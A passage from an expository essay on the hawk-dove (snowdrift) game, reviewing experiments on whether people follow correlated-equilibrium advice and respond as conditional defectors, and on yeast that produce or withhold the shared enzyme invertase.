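Everyone could also ignore the device and play the mixed equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by following its recommendations if nobody else does. But in the specialization game that Staab studies, this outcome is not evolutionarily stable if the device gives the two players opposite recommendations often enough.

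Partners who meet repeatedly can use their past moves to decide who defects next. Once one has defected while the other cooperated, they can swap roles every round. Each then averages 3 in the running example, and neither has to threaten the other, because each round's outcome is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. At R = 4, they could each earn 4 by always cooperating, but either could then gain 1 by defecting, so they would need some way to deter defection.

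Players take turns if each copies what the partner did in the previous round. If each instead does the opposite of the partner's last action, they keep the same roles forever, with one earning 5 and the other 1 in every round. Both rules work only if the players choose different actions in the first round. If two players who copy each other both begin by defecting, they will keep clashing until one breaks the pattern.

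Duffy and Feltovich re-paired the players between rounds to discourage strategies that depend on reputation. They acknowledge that fixed pairs might have coordinated without advice.

### When people follow advice

In the other 20 rounds of their experiment, Duffy and Feltovich gave each player a private recommendation. Players knew the probabilities behind the recommendations and knew they could ignore the advice. Each session used one of four devices. In the table, "advice" gives the probabilities that a pair was told to take opposite roles, to both cooperate, or to both defect.

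| Device | Advice: one each / both cooperate / both defect | Mean payoff if all obey | Obeyed "defect" | Obeyed "cooperate" | Meetings with one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 100% / 0 / 0 | 6 | 57% | 78% | 56.5% |
| "Good" | 67% / 33% / 0 | 6.33 | 74% | 73% | 57.9% |
| "Bad" | 80% / 0 / 20% | 4.8 | 48% | 63% | 48.1% |
| "Very good" | 20% / 80% / 0 | 6.8 | 51% | 61% | 46.9% |

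Players who ignored the advice and randomized would match a recommendation to defect 40% of the time and one to cooperate 60% of the time. Without advice, 49.7% of meetings had one cooperator and one defector. The traffic light and the "good" device raised that share by only seven or eight percentage points. Average payoffs rose from 5.39 without advice to 5.65 with the traffic light, and the differences between devices were not statistically significant.

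The "very good" device is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to cooperate knows that the partner has probably received the same advice and can be exploited. Obedience to this advice fell from about 75% in the early rounds to 54% in the last five. Subjects increasingly ignored attractive advice that gave them a reason to cheat, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please the experimenters.

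The "bad" recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, yet subjects followed them little more often than chance would predict. So many subjects disobeyed that the others gained almost nothing by obeying. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people follow recommendations only if the recommendations form an equilibrium and pay more than players could earn without them.

With the traffic light, subjects were much more willing to yield than to take the better role. Given how often their partners obeyed, players told to defect would have averaged about 7.0 by defecting and 6.1 by cooperating, but 43% cooperated anyway. Players told to cooperate also did better by obeying, averaging about 4.7 instead of 3.9. Both groups therefore had a reason to obey more often, and overall obedience was slightly higher in the last five rounds (70%) than across all 20 (67%).

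Distrust is one reason people disobey recommendations. Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, gave subjects private advice in a game with T = 48, R = 39, S = 9 and P = 3. The device told one player to defect and the other to cooperate 75% of the time, and told both to cooperate the rest of the time. According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed the advice about 80% of the time and earned well above the mixed-equilibrium payoff.

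With these probabilities, a player told to cooperate expects exactly 21 from either action if the partner is certain to obey. If there is any chance that the partner will disobey, and that chance is the same for advice to cooperate and advice to defect, the player does better by defecting.

When Cason and Sharma replaced the human partners with robots that always followed the advice, subjects followed it too. They did so even when another person received the robot's earnings, so concern about the other player's income doesn't explain their earlier reluctance to follow the advice. Cason and Sharma attribute that reluctance to uncertainty about what human partners would do.

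### Replying to a known action

Conditional defectors should have no such uncertainty when they know their partner's action. In *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008) asked 94 students in Bari how they would respond to each action their partner could take. Each pair had 20,000 lire (about €10) to divide. Two cooperators got half each, a defector paired with a cooperator got three quarters of the money, and two defectors got nothing.

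Each subject chose an initial action, a reply to defection and a reply to cooperation, and could assign probabilities for any of these. A computer picked one player in each pair to start, then alternated between the two players' replies until each had acted 100 times. Each player's more frequent action became their final choice and determined the payment. Under this procedure, two consistent conditional defectors always end up in different roles, because the starting player's initial action determines the other's reply.

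Neugebauer and colleagues classified subjects by the replies they leaned towards.

| Type | Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional defector | Defect | Cooperate | 53% |
| Always cooperates | Cooperate | Cooperate | 30% |
| Always defects | Defect | Defect | 6% |
| Conditional cooperator | Cooperate | Defect | 5% |

The remaining subjects chose a reply that favored neither cooperation nor defection. Conditional defectors were a small majority, and 83% of subjects were willing to yield to a defector. The two largest groups are the only two types possible in the altruism model of the snowdrift game. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates with a cooperator behaves like someone with an altruism weight of at least one half. The 11% who answered defection with defection gave up a quarter of the money to leave the partner with nothing.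 The model does not allow this because it excludes spite.

Many people reject offers this unequal in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Neugebauer and colleagues suggest that fairness costs less there. Someone who receives an equal offer in the ultimatum game earns the most by accepting it, whereas someone who meets a cooperator in hawk-dove must give up money to keep the division equal. Two cooperators in this experiment also earn no more in total than a cooperator and a defector. More people might cooperate with a cooperator at payoffs like R = 4, where doing so would increase the total.

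The way subjects answered may also have mattered. When Neugebauer and colleagues had 12 second movers choose pure replies in advance, the results were similar. But when 11 others saw their partner's actual move before replying, fewer behaved like conditional defectors. Of the five who faced a defector, two defected in return, and of the six who faced a cooperator, three cooperated. These samples are too small to settle the question, but it remains possible that people retaliate more against an actual defection than they expect to when they plan their reply.

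## Yeast that cheat when others cooperate

Like the students in Bari, who responded to a partner's known action, baker's yeast adjusts to what others do, but without identifying any partner. It makes less of a shared digestive enzyme when digested sugar is already plentiful, which usually happens because other cells have been making the enzyme. In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (*Nature*, 2009), Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden argued that this response suits a snowdrift game and called it facultative cheating, meaning cheating that depends on circumstances.

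### Sharing digested sugar

Yeast grows best on simple sugars such as glucose and fructose. Sucrose, or table sugar, is a glucose bound to a fructose. Most laboratory strains can't easily import it and instead digest it outside the cell membrane with an enzyme called invertase. As *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* explains, the cell wall holds the enzyme in place, sucrose diffuses in from the surrounding liquid, and invertase splits it. Transporters then capture some of the glucose and fructose, and the rest drifts away.

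Gore and colleagues found that a yeast cell that makes the enzyme invertase keeps only about 1% of the sugar it releases, and the rest drifts away. Making invertase therefore counts as cooperation. A strain without the invertase gene, *SUC2*, saves the resources needed to make the enzyme and lives mainly on sugar from other cells.

These facts seem to describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which non-producers should drive producers extinct. Gore and colleagues tested this by growing the two strains together in well-mixed cultures. In *Games microbes play*, a conference talk on the work, Gore reports that non-producers spread when they were rare, but that producers did too over a wide range of conditions, which allowed the strains to coexist. The review *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) accepts the snowdrift interpretation.

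In a later experiment with the same strains, Sanchez and Gore (2013, *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics*) followed this convergence in detail. They started 60 cultures with different densities and shares of producers. Each day they let the cells grow, counted both strains by their fluorescent colours and moved a small sample into fresh sucrose. Cultures that started with enough cells and producers approached a mixture with about 8.6% producers. These cultures overshot on the way because a shortage of producers made sugar scarce, which gave producers an advantage again.

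### Why keeping 1% is enough

Gore and colleagues explain the coexistence with a model in which extra sugar brings diminishing returns. A simple version shows why the diminishing returns matter. Let f be the share of producers, and measure sugar so that each cell gets 1 unit when everyone produces. A non-producer then gets 0.99f, while a producer gets 0.01 + 0.99f, but producing lowers its payoff by c.

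If growth were proportional to sugar, producing would change a cell's growth by 0.01 − c, whatever the other cells did. Producing would either always increase its growth or never do so, and the game could not be a snowdrift game.

If growth is proportional to the amount of sugar raised to the power 0.15, it rises steeply at first and then levels off. A lone producer gets only 1% of the sugar available in an all-producer population, but this gives it 0.01^0.15 = 0.50, or half the growth of that population, before subtracting the growth lost to production. When everyone else produces, the same 1% adds only 0.0015. If production reduces growth by between 0.0015 and 0.50, it is therefore worthwhile among non-producers but not among producers. The predicted share of producers is 72% for a reduction of 0.002, 10% for 0.01 and 4% for 0.02.

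Adding glucose to the medium can turn the same interaction into a prisoner's dilemma. The table uses a cost of 0.02, and in its second column every yeast cell gets an extra 0.1 units of sugar from the medium.

| Growth of a single cell | No added glucose | Added glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-producer among producers (T) | 0.998 | 1.013 |
| Producer among producers (R) | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Non-producer among non-producers (P) | 0 | 0.708 |
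| Producer among non-producers (S) | 0.481 | 0.698 |

With added glucose, non-producers no longer depend on producers to survive. A lone producer then gains less growth from the sugar it keeps than it loses by making the enzyme, so the payoff for mutual defection (P) exceeds the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S).

Gore and colleagues shifted real cultures in the same direction by adding glucose or by limiting histidine, an amino acid that the non-producer strain could make but the producer strain could not. Limiting histidine put cooperators at a greater disadvantage. Either change reduced the share of producers, and a large enough change let non-producers take over.

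*Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2013) describes an experiment that used the same gene to set up a prisoner's dilemma, and notes that shaken cultures in a minimal sucrose medium had instead followed the snowdrift pattern. Whether yeast plays a snowdrift game therefore depends on the medium as well as the genes.

### How closely yeast resembles a conditional defector

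Wild-type yeast, which has a working *SUC2* gene, makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful, because glucose suppresses the gene. Glucose accumulates when many neighbours produce invertase, so a cell reduces its own production. When most neighbours are non-producers, glucose stays scarce and the cell keeps producing. The cell thus tends to do the opposite of what its neighbours do, as a conditional defector would.

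Gore describes this as the optimal strategy for a snowdrift game, because "wildtype cells cooperate only when competing against cheater cells". The simple model supports the direction of the response. At a cost of 0.02, producing invertase increases a cell's growth when other cells supply less than about 4% of the sugar that an all-producer population would, and reduces it when they supply more. A cell's best reply is therefore to stop producing at about that level.

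The word "only" is too strong, though. An all-wild-type culture can live on sucrose, so at least some of its cells must produce invertase even without non-producers present. A response in the right direction also doesn't prove that yeast switches at the best point. A direct test would compare wild-type yeast with an otherwise identical strain that couldn't reduce its invertase production.

The parallel is also limited because the glucose a cell detects reflects the combined activity of many neighbours, so the cell can't defect against one and cooperate with another. It responds the same way to glucose added by an experimenter. Its situation is closer to that of the students in Oprea and colleagues' experiment, who earned their average payoff against a whole group, than to that of a player facing a single opponent.

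In a well-mixed culture, identical wild-type cells all receive roughly the same signal, so no cue leads half of them to produce and the other half to stop. If each cell follows its best reply, production should therefore fall across the whole population to something like the mixed equilibrium.

The strains in Gore and colleagues' cultures do differ genetically. The non-producer is a committed defector, since it can't make invertase whatever its neighbours do. The mixture in the flask is therefore more like the first section's balance of committed and conditional defectors than a population of cooperate-defect pairs. If cells from Sanchez and Gore's final mixture were paired at random, 84% of pairs would contain two non-producers and 16% would contain one cell of each kind.

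Ibrahim (2022), in *The conditional defector strategies can violate the most crucial supporting mechanisms*, uses the term "conditional defector" differently, for a cheater that sometimes cooperates, or gives up some of its profit, to survive. In Ibrahim's simulations, such cheaters took over by sharing the burden of moving to new areas or by taking less to avoid detection and punishment.

### Later experiments and objections

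Recent work on another yeast species suggests that cheaters' success depends on how often they encounter cooperators. In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026) studied cells that form clusters and sink quickly. A second, cheating strain grows faster but can sink quickly only by attaching to these clusters. Each day for 15 days, the researchers let the cultures settle for seven minutes and kept only cells from the bottom. The cheating strain declined more slowly in denser cultures because its cells attached to clusters more often.

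Zorrilla González and Travisano interpret this as a snowdrift game, but their evidence is weaker than that from the invertase experiments. The cheaters' share fell at every density. The two researchers projected the stable mixtures from fitted curves and did not test whether each strain could spread when rare.

Diminishing returns alone are also not enough to produce coexistence. In the model in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, benefits level off, yet populations end up either entirely social or entirely asocial. The calculation above suggests that the invertase system differs partly because producers keep a private share of the sugar. Without that share, both strains would get the same amount of sugar, and producers would always grow more slowly because they make the enzyme.

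Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) use this yeast in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* to question whether game theory is the right starting point. The replicator dynamic assumes that individuals reproduce at different rates only because of their payoffs from the game. But an invertase producer surrounded by sucrose can grow faster than a non-producer even when both are too rare to interact.

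They allow for this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species. For two types with population sizes n₁ and n₂, the growth rate per individual of type i is

rᵢ + aᵢ₁n₁ + aᵢ₂n₂,

where rᵢ is the type's growth rate when rare and the other terms measure the effects of interactions. In one example, the interaction terms are a₁₁ = −3, a₁₂ = −5, a₂₁ = 1 and a₂₂ = −4, which have the order of payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. If both types have a growth rate of 1 when rare, defectors (type 2) eliminate cooperators (type 1). If cooperators have a rate of 2 instead, they settle at 37.5% of the population.

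This is a strong objection to predicting a prisoner's dilemma merely because an enzyme takes resources to make and benefits others. It is weaker against Gore and colleagues' model, whose payoff S already includes the lone producer's advantage. Whether to call that advantage a payoff or a difference in growth rates is partly a choice of terms. But payoffs that depend only on the two strains' shares still leave out changes in the total number of cells, which matter in this system.

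*Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve* (Lindsay, Holder and colleagues, 2024) more directly challenges the claim that wild-type yeast regulates invertase optimally. The study used a different strain, whose non-producers can import sucrose and digest it slowly inside the cell. Because these non-producers can live without producers, P is higher than in the original system. In one-day contests, non-producers beat producers whether producers made up 1% or 90% of the culture, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

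Over about 100 generations, producers fell only from about 10% to 6% of the mixed cultures and then persisted. Lindsay and colleagues isolated three producers from these cultures and three that had evolved without non-producers. All six released more invertase than their ancestor. The researchers then built a strain with an extra copy of *SUC2* that was always switched on. This strain outcompeted the wild type, and non-producers that started at 10% could not spread in its cultures.

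Lindsay and colleagues give two reasons. First, extra invertase releases more sugar, and yeast uses sugar less efficiently when taking it up quickly. This reduces the advantage non-producers had from growing more slowly and efficiently. Second, the extra glucose causes producers to make more sugar transporters, so they keep a larger share of the sugar they release. Gore and colleagues had treated that share as independent of how much invertase a cell makes.

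Producing less when others produce is therefore not always the best reply, even for yeast living on sucrose. The engineered strain made more invertase as well as making it continuously, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of glucose suppression. The comparison also used a strain with different growth options, so it doesn't overturn the original coexistence result.

Genetically identical yeast can divide into roles by chance. Healey, Axelrod and Gore (2016), in *Negative frequency‐dependent interactions can underlie phenotypic heterogeneity in a clonal microbial population*, grew yeast on a mixture of glucose and galactose, a sugar that yeast need a separate set of genes to metabolize. In the same medium, some wild-type cells switched these genes on and others left them off. To test whether this was a mixed strategy, they engineered one strain to keep the genes on and another to keep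 them off.

Each engineered strain spread when rare, and the two reached equilibrium when about 40% of cells had the genes on. The wild type could invade either strain, but neither could invade it. In a further experiment, a population whose cells initially all behaved alike evolved a mixture of the two behaviours. Random differences in gene activity thus let a single genotype play both roles, which it could not do if all its cells responded to the shared medium in the same way. But each cell acts independently, as in the mixed equilibrium of hawk-dove, and nothing pairs it with a cell in the opposite role.

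Healey and colleagues found that cultures with more galactose users than the stable mixture grew faster, but the galactose users in them would have had fewer offspring than the other cells. Selection equalized the two types' reproductive success, which left the population growing more slowly than it could have, as at the mixed equilibrium in the running example.

It is less certain whether invertase cheating matters in nature. *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (Bozdag and Greig, 2014) reports that all 110 wild strains examined produced invertase. Three strains from sucrose-rich nectar had extra copies of the invertase gene and made more of it. This suggests that differences between strains may reflect local sucrose supply rather than a history of cheating.

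Spatial structure may be one reason producers do better outside a shaken flask. When cells stay near each other, more of the sugar a producer releases can reach its relatives. Gore reports that spatial structure always helped cooperation in the yeast experiments, although theory had predicted that it could reduce cooperation in a snowdrift game.

In experiments and a mathematical model of invertase production, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found that a mixture of producers and non-producers can sometimes do better than producers alone (*A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*). Yeast use sugar inefficiently when it is plentiful, which helps explain why more invertase production doesn't always mean more growth. Similarly, in the running example at R = 2, universal cooperation doesn't give the highest average payoff.

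Sanchez and Gore found no such gain in their cultures, but mixtures reached 57,800 cells per microlitre, nearly the density of pure producers (59,600). Having so few producers made the mixtures more vulnerable to heavy dilution. When Sanchez and Gore diluted six cultures of each kind 32,000-fold for one day instead of the usual 667-fold, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixtures died out. In populations that start too small, producers can increase their share and still go extinct, because there are too few of them to release the sugar the population needs.
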